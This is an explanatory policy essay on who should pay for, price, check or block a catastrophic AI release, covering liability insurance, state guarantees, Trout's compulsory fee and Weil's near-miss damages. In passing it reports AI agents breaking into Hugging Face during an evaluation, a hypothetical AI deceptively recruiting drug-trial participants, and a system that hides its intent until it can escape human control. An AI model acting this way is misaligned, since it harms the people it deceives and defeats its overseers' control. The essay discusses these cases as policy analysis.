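# Who should stand behind a dangerous AI release: state guarantors, private insurers and pre-release certification

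## What it means to insure or guarantee an AI release

Insuring or guaranteeing an AI release means deciding, before a developer makes a new model available to outsiders, who will pay for harm the developer could not pay for alone. Most of the vocabulary comes from insurance and accident law. Regulation comes in early because whoever promises to pay for a disaster will usually want some say in whether it can happen.

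Suppose a developer has trained a model and wants to sell access to it. Its testers find that the model could give an amateur expert-level help in making a pathogen and could break into the control systems of a regional power grid. The developer adds safeguards and believes they will work.

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a very large model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.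 The pathogen case meets this definition. The grid attack meets it only if the model acted more or less alone, so an attack that a person steered throughout would fall outside the definition even if it caused the same blackout.

Suppose the developer releases the model and the grid goes down. Who pays, and who could have stopped it?

### From the injured person to the payer

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under a negligence rule, the injured person has to show that the developer took too little care. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the developer's product or activity caused the harm. Both rules determine who owes compensation, but neither ensures that it is paid.

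Under an insurance policy, the policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to cover certain losses if they occur. The relevant kind here is liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to other people. A deductible leaves the first part of a loss with the policyholder, a limit caps what the insurer will pay, and an exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy. Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so that one very large claim does not bankrupt them.

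A guarantee is a promise to meet someone else's obligation if they cannot. The guarantor of an AI release normally owes nothing until the developer's money has run out. It can in principle try to recover what it paid from the developer afterwards, which an insurer ordinarily cannot do with its own customer.

An example with invented figures shows how these fit together. The blackout stops a man's home ventilator and leaves him permanently disabled. He sues the developer and wins $2 million, as do 1,499 other people, so the developer owes $3 billion.

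The developer passes the claim to its insurer, where a claims adjuster checks whether the policy covers the loss, works out the amount, and pays or refuses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect the main difficulty with AI claims to be establishing what happened and why. The adjuster may have to determine whether the fault lay in the model or in a product that another firm built on it. Without logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the adjuster has little to go on except the policyholder's account.

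Today an insurer would probably deny a claim for a grid failure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject.)

Suppose instead that the developer had bought cover written for this kind of event, with a deductible of $10 million and a limit of $500 million. The 1,500 claimants would share that limit. They would also share a lower per-claim limit if the policy had one, because insurers commonly treat all losses from one error as one claim. In Trout's example, a data breach affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits against a company with a $5 million per-claim limit. The insurer would still pay at most $5 million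 in total.

The developer therefore pays the first $10 million and the insurer pays the next $500 million. If the insurer had reinsured everything above $100 million on this policy, its reinsurers reimburse it for $400 million, but the victims never deal with them. That leaves $2.49 billion owing. The developer pays its remaining $1 billion in assets and goes bankrupt. The victims have now collected $1.51 billion, and each of them, including the disabled man, has received about half of their award. Unless a guarantor pays the remaining $1.49 billion, the victims lose it.

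### What the promise does to the developer's care

A developer in that position is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so damages beyond its assets do not deter it. The effect on safety can be large. Suppose a $20 million precaution would eliminate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $30 billion disaster. The precaution is worth $30 million to society (a thousandth of $30 billion), which is more than it costs. But it is worth only $1 million to an uninsured developer with $1 billion to lose, so a board that looks only at its own balance sheet will reject it.

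Insurance can make this worse through moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. If the policy covers everything the developer could lose, and careful and careless developers pay the same premium, even the $1 million reason for caution disappears. According to Trout, insurers counter this with deductibles, premiums priced for the individual customer, monitoring, safety conditions on coverage, and refusal to pay after gross negligence. He says that whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard depends on the policyholder, the risk, and the structure of the insurance market.

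*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that no government can credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without relief. Governments are therefore already implicit, unpaid guarantors. The prospect of a rescue encourages carelessness, a problem known as charity hazard.

A state that gives an explicit guarantee can reinsure the developer's insurers or cover the developer directly. Trout's 2024 proposal is for direct cover, with a compulsory fee on each large training run, because the government can then influence the developer's incentives without going through insurers.

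### Who could have stopped the release

The developer could have, obviously. Outside the company the answer is murkier, at least in the United States.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a model, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The report does not need anyone's approval. At federal level, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also selects models by their cyberattack ability, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The administration finalised the framework in August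 2026 but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The federal centre that assesses new models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). It has no permanent head and no longer regularly publishes its findings.

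In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to immediately restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds; the Commerce Department later lifted the order (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*, October 2026). Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) says two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. The government used export controls, not an AI safety law. In response to the episode, the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (October 2026) objects that the executive branch can in effect pull a model from the market without rules for when it may do so and without having to publish its reasons.

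Congress has discussed a clearer power but has not enacted one. CNA reports that, before leaving for the election break, senators debated a bill to let the government block unsafe releases, with its decisions open to appeal in the federal courts. House members had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision at the start of December.

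### Release and internal deployment

A release makes a model available outside its developer. The developer can offer the model as a paid service, which it can switch off, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so an order to halt it is of little use after publication.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, such as when employees write code with it or set it to work on the next model. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer "deploys" a model only if it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and the main purpose isn't to develop or evaluate the model. Limited releases probably count as deployment under this definition. Trout and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld an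 earlier Mythos model from the public but gave operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could patch their systems. That looks like use by third parties, although almost nobody could buy access to the model.

A model can injure outsiders without being released, which matters to whoever pays for the losses. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Cato Institute cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating. Insurance that begins on release day would not cover such a loss, and a check just before release would come too late. That is why Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". California asks less of large developers, who send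 the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

### Four jobs under one word

People who want "protection" against a dangerous release may have any of four jobs in mind:

- paying the victims;
- pricing the risk, so that a developer finds it cheaper to take care;
- checking a model before release;
- refusing a release, or halting one that has already happened.

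Compensating victims, pricing risk, checking models and stopping their release are separate jobs, and an arrangement can do one without doing the others. A fund can pay victims but price risk badly. In the American nuclear scheme, indemnity fees rose with a plant's maximum power output and took no account of how carefully it was run. A fee can also price a risk that no fund could cover. Trout's 2024 scheme includes even existential risks, where there might be nobody left to compensate, so the fee for those risks works as a tax on danger. The federal testing centre checks models but cannot refuse them, and the June order halted models without compensating anyone.

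Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that separates evaluating AI models from seeking to halt them. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, registered outside evaluators would review developers and their models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only the department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The threshold, which is close to California's, is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

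A single body could also pay the victims, set the fee, inspect the model and block its release. A state guarantor would do all four if the law forbade release without its guarantee. A private insurer routinely does the first three, but its refusal to insure a model blocks the release only where cover is compulsory. Whether a state or an insurer protects the public better therefore depends on which job is meant, since the body with the most money may not know the most about models.

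### The main arrangements

Five arrangements are mainly about money. A single public guarantor is a government body that backs every developer's liability for a catastrophe, usually for a fee. Competing insurers are private companies that each assess a developer's risk and bid to cover it. A syndicate is a group of backers who underwrite a risk together, and several syndicates often share a large risk, each taking a stated percentage. In an industry mutual, the developers own the insurer and in effect insure one another. In a layered scheme, private insurers cover the first losses, the industry as a whole covers the next, and the state covers the rest.

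Two more arrangements check models but pay no compensation. Licensed verifiers, also called independent verification organizations, are private bodies that a government authorises to examine developers' safety measures. Hardware certification relies on a sealed area of a chip, which can produce a signed record of the code that ran there. An outsider can use this record to confirm that a particular test was run on a particular model, without relying on the developer's word.

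## Which losses money can cover

Money can repair only some of the harm from a dangerous release, so anyone designing a guarantee has to start by distinguishing between ordinary losses, large but payable losses, and losses that no fund could compensate.

An ordinary loss is one that a single insurance policy can pay. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false statements, a case that appears in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

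A large but payable loss exceeds any one insurance policy and may exceed everything the developer owns. But insurers, other developers and taxpayers could raise the money between them, and there are people alive to receive it. The $3 billion blackout is one example. The upper limit of this category depends on who pays. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, uses COVID-19 as a yardstick. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any private pool of capital could cover. A government could borrow some of that sum, but it would repay the debt by taxing much the same people who had suffered the loss, so compensation at that scale would mostly redistribute the loss.

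Some losses are too large for any fund to cover. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, a million deaths would come to $5 trillion. Other losses cannot be compensated because the courts have stopped working, or because nobody is left to sue or be paid.

A developer's single decision to release a model can lead to losses in all three groups. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could lead to one laboratory infection, a regional outbreak or a pandemic. A fund large enough only for the regional outbreak would not cover the pandemic.

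### The insurer's nine tests

Insurers judge whether private capital can carry a risk using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern whether an underwriter can calculate a price, two whether buyer and seller can agree on terms, and two whether society and the law will accept the cover. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied all nine to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank.

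| Criterion | What the insurer needs | What Jia and colleagues found for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses that occur by chance | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case within the insurer's means | Fails: one fault can cause massive disruption across many firms |
| Average loss amount | A moderate typical claim | Fails: misinformation or regulatory fines can be very costly |
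| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to learn from | Little data so far, but enough losses likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Nearly as much knowledge as the customer has | Fails: insurers struggle to verify the risks and how firms manage them |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes prices up, especially for small firms |
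| Acceptable coverage limits | A limit high enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Consistency with public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law that allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS relies on this assessment but reports it inconsistently. Its opening judgments list loss frequency instead of average loss among the three failures, and treat the other six criteria as strained. Its detailed discussion lists the same three failures as Jia and colleagues, and counts five criteria as strained and one as sound. The slip matters because a shortage of claims will probably resolve with time, whereas more claims would show insurers how widely the losses vary without making them vary less.

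Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. They rated the risks of everyday business use, such as wrong answers, copyright claims and biased output, and left wider societal risks for separate study. A release that could black out a region is a harder case on each of the three failed criteria.

Maximum possible loss is the worst of them, because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer covers 10,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims costing $100 million, with a standard deviation of about $10 million. A reserve of $130 million will nearly always be enough.

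If all 10,000 firms use one model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits all of them together, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it needs roughly 75 times the capital to sell the same cover. Reinsurance helps less than usual because the reinsurer's other customers are exposed to the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

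On average loss, CSIS gives a range from the Air Canada case, which involved hundreds of dollars, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes all of it to one failure, the confident generation of false content. The settlement fits that explanation poorly because it had nothing to do with false statements. Without it, the range still extends to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

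Whoever insures a release would have to price the cover just beforehand, when the developer's information advantage is greatest. The insurer sees only the test results the developer chooses to share. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models at all, partly because developers restrict access to the most capable ones and partly because models have outgrown the public benchmarks.

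### What insurers were selling in late 2026

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk today falls under policies that don't mention AI, which the trade calls silent cover, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

Insurers have been gaining the right to remove silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes the broadest as removing cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CSIS dates it to 1 January 2026. Individual insurers have also written their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's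 bars claims over any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage, CSIS reports, citing the news site The Information, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions during the year. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

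However, a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and many insurers have not used theirs. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the 2,369 records as "in force", which overstates how far the withdrawal has gone. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, and CSIS reports that the company has no current plans to apply the exclusion. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far and advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions that never mention AI.

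AI exclusions also face commercial resistance. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will recommend its clients look elsewhere if they impose them. Exclusions may be awkward to apply too, because, as Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) points out, it can be hard to prove whether AI was involved in an incident.

CSIS also offers a grid of 14 AI perils and eight types of corporate policy as evidence that insurers are retreating. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 cells as "excluded". The grid is weaker evidence than that count suggests, because the Geneva Association adapted it from work that Aon published in 2023, before the standard exclusions existed. Many of the cells would also read "excluded" for any technology, since employment policies, for example, aren't meant to cover patent infringement.

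A small specialist market sells insurance that explicitly covers AI. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Munich Re offer up to $50 million. Bloomberg Law warns that some of these policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read literally, the black-box exclusion would rule out any frontier model.

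The developers themselves can buy more cover than that, but not nearly enough. OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report. That is less than the hypothetical $500 million policy in the blackout example. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

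Anthropic gives its own investors a similar warning in its share prospectus. After a catastrophic AI incident, it says in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to underwrite the exposure. The company also says it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms or at all, the National Law Review reports. The warning is weak evidence by itself, because a company about to sell shares has every reason to list possible risks, since disclosed risks are harder to sue over. It is more credible because Kalinich and Lewin-Smith, who arrange and sell insurance for a living, describe the same shortage.

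Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worry about insuring AI liability is exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI without mentioning it, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. They also want courts and insurers to consider each category of AI liability separately. Insurers are familiar with bodily injury and property damage, and difficulty in insuring some other kind of AI liability need not affect cover for these.

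For ordinary losses they are probably right. Silent cover still exists, explicit cover is growing, and the Geneva Association expects more AI risks to become insurable as insurers gain experience. Their argument is much weaker for a catastrophic release. If the American cyber insurance industry's annual revenue is $16.6 billion, that equals about 3% of a $500 billion loss. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took some 20 years to mature, and a developer deciding on a release this winter cannot wait that long. Taking the categories one at a time also does not help when one faulty model triggers claims in several of them at once.

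### How much money has to stand behind a judgment

The gap between $300 million and the losses from a catastrophe affects both victims' chances of being paid and which precautions a developer finds worth buying.

Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in losses, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would cut society's expected loss from $500 million to $250 million. That reduction exceeds the precaution's cost, so the developer ought to take it.

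The developer has only $20 billion to lose, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss from $20 million to $10 million. Because the precaution costs ten times what it saves the developer, the developer will skip it, like the judgment-proof developer in the earlier example.

Let *c* be the cost of the precaution, *d* the reduction in the chance of disaster, *L* the loss and *A* the funds that a court could reach. The precaution is worthwhile for society when *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, but if *A* is smaller than *L*, it is worthwhile for the developer only when *d* × *A* is greater than *c*. Here *d* is 1 in 2,000 and *c* is $100 million, so *A* would have to exceed $200 billion. This assumes that courts would hold the developer liable for the whole loss. If there were only an even chance of that, the threshold would double to $400 billion.

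Insurance can in principle fill the gap. If the developer had to carry $180 billion of cover on top of its own $20 billion, a premium equal to the expected claims would be $180 million without the precaution and $90 million with it. The $90 million saving and the $10 million reduction in the developer's own risk would together just cover the cost of the precaution. This works only if the insurer can verify the precaution and cuts the premium to match, and nobody sells a policy that large. With $300 million of cover, the precaution would save $150,000 in premiums.

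An insurer can be judgment-proof too, as Weil points out. Suppose one with $5 billion of capital sold the $180 billion policy anyway. It could lose at most $5 billion, so its expected loss would be $5 million, and competition would push the premium down towards that figure instead of $180 million. The premium would then carry almost no information about the catastrophe. The US government could mandate the cover, but it would also have to make sure the insurer could pay.

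A $20 billion firm is small compared with today's leading developers. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash before its share sale at $131 billion. With the roughly $107 billion it then raised, the company would exceed the $200 billion threshold. But The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. Victims who win a judgment could therefore have to compete with its suppliers for the same money.

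A high market value can give a company's shareholders good reason to prevent a disaster, but it doesn't ensure that the company could pay the victims. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Suppose the disaster destroyed all of that value because customers left and the government halted the model. Halving a 1-in-1,000 chance of that loss would be worth $875 million to the shareholders, so they should want the company to take the $100 million precaution. The victims might still collect little, because most of the company's value lies in profits it has yet to earn, and the disaster would wipe those out.

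Even that incentive becomes too weak as the possible loss grows. For a disaster as costly as COVID-19 was to the United States, halving a 1-in-1,000 chance is worth $8 billion to society. It is still worth at most $875 million to Anthropic's shareholders, who would turn down any precaution costing between those two amounts. A small developer that publishes its weights has far less to lose and might turn down nearly every precaution.

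### Paying before the disaster

Insurance that pays afterwards makes no sense for the worst losses. An insurer could sell a developer cover against human extinction very cheaply, because no one would survive to make a claim. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance", in which the developer makes advance payments to everyone it puts at risk.

He presents the payment as a trade. People already live with a tiny risk that an aeroplane will fall on their house, and in principle the airline could pay each of them a small sum for accepting it. Similarly, a developer that endangers everyone would owe everyone a payment. The amount would depend on how the developer behaves, making reckless work unaffordable and careful work cheaper. If the gains from AI are as large as developers believe, they could pay partly with a share of those gains and still profit. Because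 the money is due before anything goes wrong, developers could not avoid paying it by going bankrupt after a disaster.

Soares does not claim to have a full scheme, and he lists several of the difficulties. Someone has to estimate the risk, value the future that would be lost, and decide whether people not yet born count and who would be paid on their behalf. If developers can borrow against the future value of AI, perhaps they should borrow only against what they add to it, since a more careful company might have produced the same benefits a little later.

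The first problem with the idea is the price. Suppose each of 8 billion people would accept $5 (again, an invented figure) to bear a one-in-a-million chance of death. A release with that chance of killing everyone would cost the developer $40 billion, more than twice the $17 billion of revenue that Gulf News gives for Anthropic's third quarter. At the same rate, a 1-in-1,000 chance would cost $5,000 a person, or $40 trillion, which no company could pay.

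Nobody can show which of those probabilities is closer to the truth, so the price is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Charging a constant rate also favors the developer, because many people who would accept $5 for a one-in-a-million risk would not accept $5,000 for a risk a thousand times greater, and some would refuse any sum.

Those refusals also make enforcement difficult. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person stop the release, but without that requirement the payment is a compulsory purchase, and a rich enough developer can buy the right to endanger people who said no. A government could charge developers in its own territory and pay its own citizens, but the risk would fall on foreigners as well. Soares would ideally avoid government force and have all civilised people refuse to trade with a developer that neither paid nor shut down. He doubts that the world can organise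 this, so he turns to states to halt development as a last resort.

Trout's compulsory fee on large training runs is the closest alternative that a government could collect. It still charges for danger, but it doesn't require individuals' consent or pay them. Officials could set the fee and enforce it, though they would still be guessing at the probability of harm. Even a fee that is too low would make the most dangerous work somewhat less attractive, provided the fee rises with the danger.

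### Damages for a near miss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make developers pay after something has gone wrong but before a catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he starts from strict liability. He argues that under ordinary negligence law, a developer that had done all the standard testing would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He would treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

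Weil then adds punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. The harm is small enough to compensate, but the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable one might have waited for a bigger opportunity. Weil would have the developer pay for the injuries and for the uninsurable risk it took by training and deploying such a system.

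This works better the more near misses there are for every catastrophe. For the developer to bear the full expected cost of a catastrophe, the damages for each near miss must equal the catastrophic loss divided by the number of near misses per catastrophe. Using Weil's figures, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there are 10.

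In the $500 billion example, if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, damages would be $500 million for each near miss, which the $20 billion developer could pay. If there were only ten, damages would be $50 billion each, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The threat of damages would still give it some incentive to take precautions. If the precaution halved the near misses as well as the catastrophes, it would save the developer about $110 million in expectation, just enough to justify spending $100 million on it. For society, it would be worth spending up to $250 million.

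To set the award, a court would have to estimate the size of the risk, and Weil says researchers still need to develop methods for this. One side's expert might put the chance of catastrophe a thousand times higher than the other side's, and the damages would differ by the same factor. Soares's payment is impossible to price because it depends on the same missing estimate, although the court would at least have a real incident to examine.

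American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. If the drug trial's victims won $10 million in compensation, the punitive damages might stop at about $90 million, well below the $500 million required even when near misses are common.

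The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how a frightening incident could leave a court with very little provable loss on which to base an award. It revealed weakened safeguards and broken containment, which Weil says are the failures the gravest scenarios would involve. But according to CSIS, the agents touched no customer data and stole nothing. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and OpenAI has not agreed.

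The threat of large damages would also give developers a reason to keep quiet about near misses, since a company that reported one would supply evidence against itself. The method is weakest against the system Weil fears most, one that behaves well until it can break free of human control, because that system might give no warning. He accepts that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

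## A single public guarantor

A government acting as the single guarantor would cover what developers could not pay and charge them for that cover. It can charge a developer for dangerous work before an incident happens and without waiting for a court to estimate the risk.

The first argument for a state guarantor is that it can cover larger losses than private insurers can. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurability at about $20 billion, and a pandemic or a long blackout could cost many times that. A private insurer has to hold its capital before a disaster, whereas a government can borrow afterward and repay the debt from taxes over decades, so it can promise far more than it has set aside.

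The state may also know more about the danger. Intelligence agencies learn which groups are trying to make a pathogen and which power companies a foreign government has already hacked, and they can share little of this with an insurer. This information matters because the same model is more dangerous when a group trying to make a pathogen is looking for help. Government testers may also get access to restricted models that underwriters cannot examine. In the United States, the government's advantage is still mostly unrealised, because developers choose whether to share a model and the federal testing centre is small. Basing a fee on secret evidence is also awkward, because a developer cannot dispute figures it isn't allowed to see.

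### The rescue everyone expects

The remaining argument is that the state will end up paying anyway. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive said that, given the economic impact he expects from AI, "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, called that role inevitable but did not want the government to become the insurer of first resort. Altman agreed, and said he did not want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies. This would be the worst combination for taxpayers, who would carry the risk without being paid for it.

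At about the same time, OpenAI's finance chief said she expected a federal "backstop", though Gizmodo reports that she meant help with financing data centres, not disaster claims. The White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout, and Altman wrote in a post quoted by PC Gamer, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." But a government could let OpenAI fail and still pay for the hospital beds and grid repairs. Trout also counts emergency containment, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts as charity, because each lets the developer leave part of the cost to others.

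In the earlier example, a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in losses, and a $100 million precaution that halves the chance saves the $20 billion developer only $10 million in expected losses. If its managers believe that the government considers the company too important to lose and would leave it with $15 billion after a disaster, they have only $5 billion at stake, and the expected saving falls to $2.5 million. The expectation of a rescue therefore removes three quarters of an incentive that was already too weak, an effect known as charity hazard.

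A fee can restore the developer's incentive to take the precaution if the fee is lower when the developer takes it. The state would bear $495 billion of the loss, so a fair fee is $495 million without the precaution and $247.5 million with it. The precaution then saves the developer $247.5 million in fees and $2.5 million in its own expected losses. The total of $250 million equals the precaution's value to society. A flat fee of $495 million would raise at least as much money, but the precaution would again save the developer only $2.5 million. If the government waits until after the disaster to charge the developer, the developer may be bankrupt.

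Governments have seldom managed to charge like this. According to Trout, the American flood insurance programme has struggled with its pricing and finances. It probably hasn't made policyholders careless, but only because of quirks of human psychology. The American terrorism programme, which reinsures private insurers, charges an essentially flat rate, and only after an attack. Comparison with similar programmes in other rich countries suggests that it has made American insurers less careful.

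Trout also sees a reason to expect less charity hazard in AI. A disaster might provoke a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, and managers who fear that have good reason to be careful. But a government that cracked down on the industry would still treat the injured, so a backlash would not rule out all public help.

### Trout's compulsory scheme

Trout's 2024 proposal, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, is an attempt to charge a fee that follows the risk.

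Every developer would have to join the scheme before training a model above a threshold of "effective compute". This is the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a government agency's estimate of how efficient the algorithms are. If a new method achieves with one calculation what used to take ten, the agency would count each calculation as ten. Developers would be strictly liable for disasters the scheme covers, and nobody else would be liable for them. Trout argues for this because developers can prevent such disasters more cheaply than anyone else.

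The developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on two estimates. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the dollar value of the harm from each disaster scenario, and surveyed experts would estimate its probability. If the experts put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, that scenario would add $50 million to the fee.

The same arithmetic applies to extinction. At $5 million per death, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $40 billion to the fee. This is the same amount as in the example of Soares's advance payments, and the probability would be just as hard to check.

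Trout suggests running the survey about once a year. Respondents would estimate, for example, how likely a given disaster is within a given time if someone trains a model of a given size. The results would set the scale of fees until the next survey. To train a frontier model during that period, a developer would need to have taken part in the last survey, and developers that had answered several in a row could get a small discount.

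The survey includes developers because they know things about their models that outsiders do not. Inspectors could try to uncover this information, but Trout expects a survey to be cheaper and safer, since a developer can report a probability without revealing the secrets behind it. An intelligence agency could do the same, and Trout would let government agencies answer where they have no conflict of interest.

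A developer has a reason to understate the danger because it pays the fee. Trout offers two remedies. The government could pay developers enough for honest answers to make lying unprofitable, or it could ignore each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Under the second remedy, a developer that understated the risk would lower only its competitors' fees. Developers would still all pay less if they all lied, but each could gain by answering honestly instead.

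Developers' public statements are a poor guide to what they would say in such a survey. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That estimate is about AI as a whole and costs him nothing to give, but an answer about his own company's next training run could cost Anthropic billions.

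Trout recommends making the fee a function of effective compute, but a fee based on compute alone would share a fault of the old nuclear fees, which ignored how carefully operators ran their plants. Two developers who trained models with the same amount of compute would pay the same fee, even if one had far better safeguards. Trout does mention an "individualized" fee, which suggests that the survey could ask about each developer separately, but he does not explain how this would work.

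The other weakness is that the fee is charged when training starts, when nobody can test the finished model and the developer may not have decided whether to sell access or publish the weights. Charging then does cover accidents during internal deployment, which cover starting on release day would miss, but anyone adopting the scheme would probably want a second charge at release.

### Paying experts for honest answers

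Insurers can check their estimates against claims, but if an expert says that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the government will probably never find out whether that estimate was right. It therefore cannot simply pay experts for accuracy. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004.

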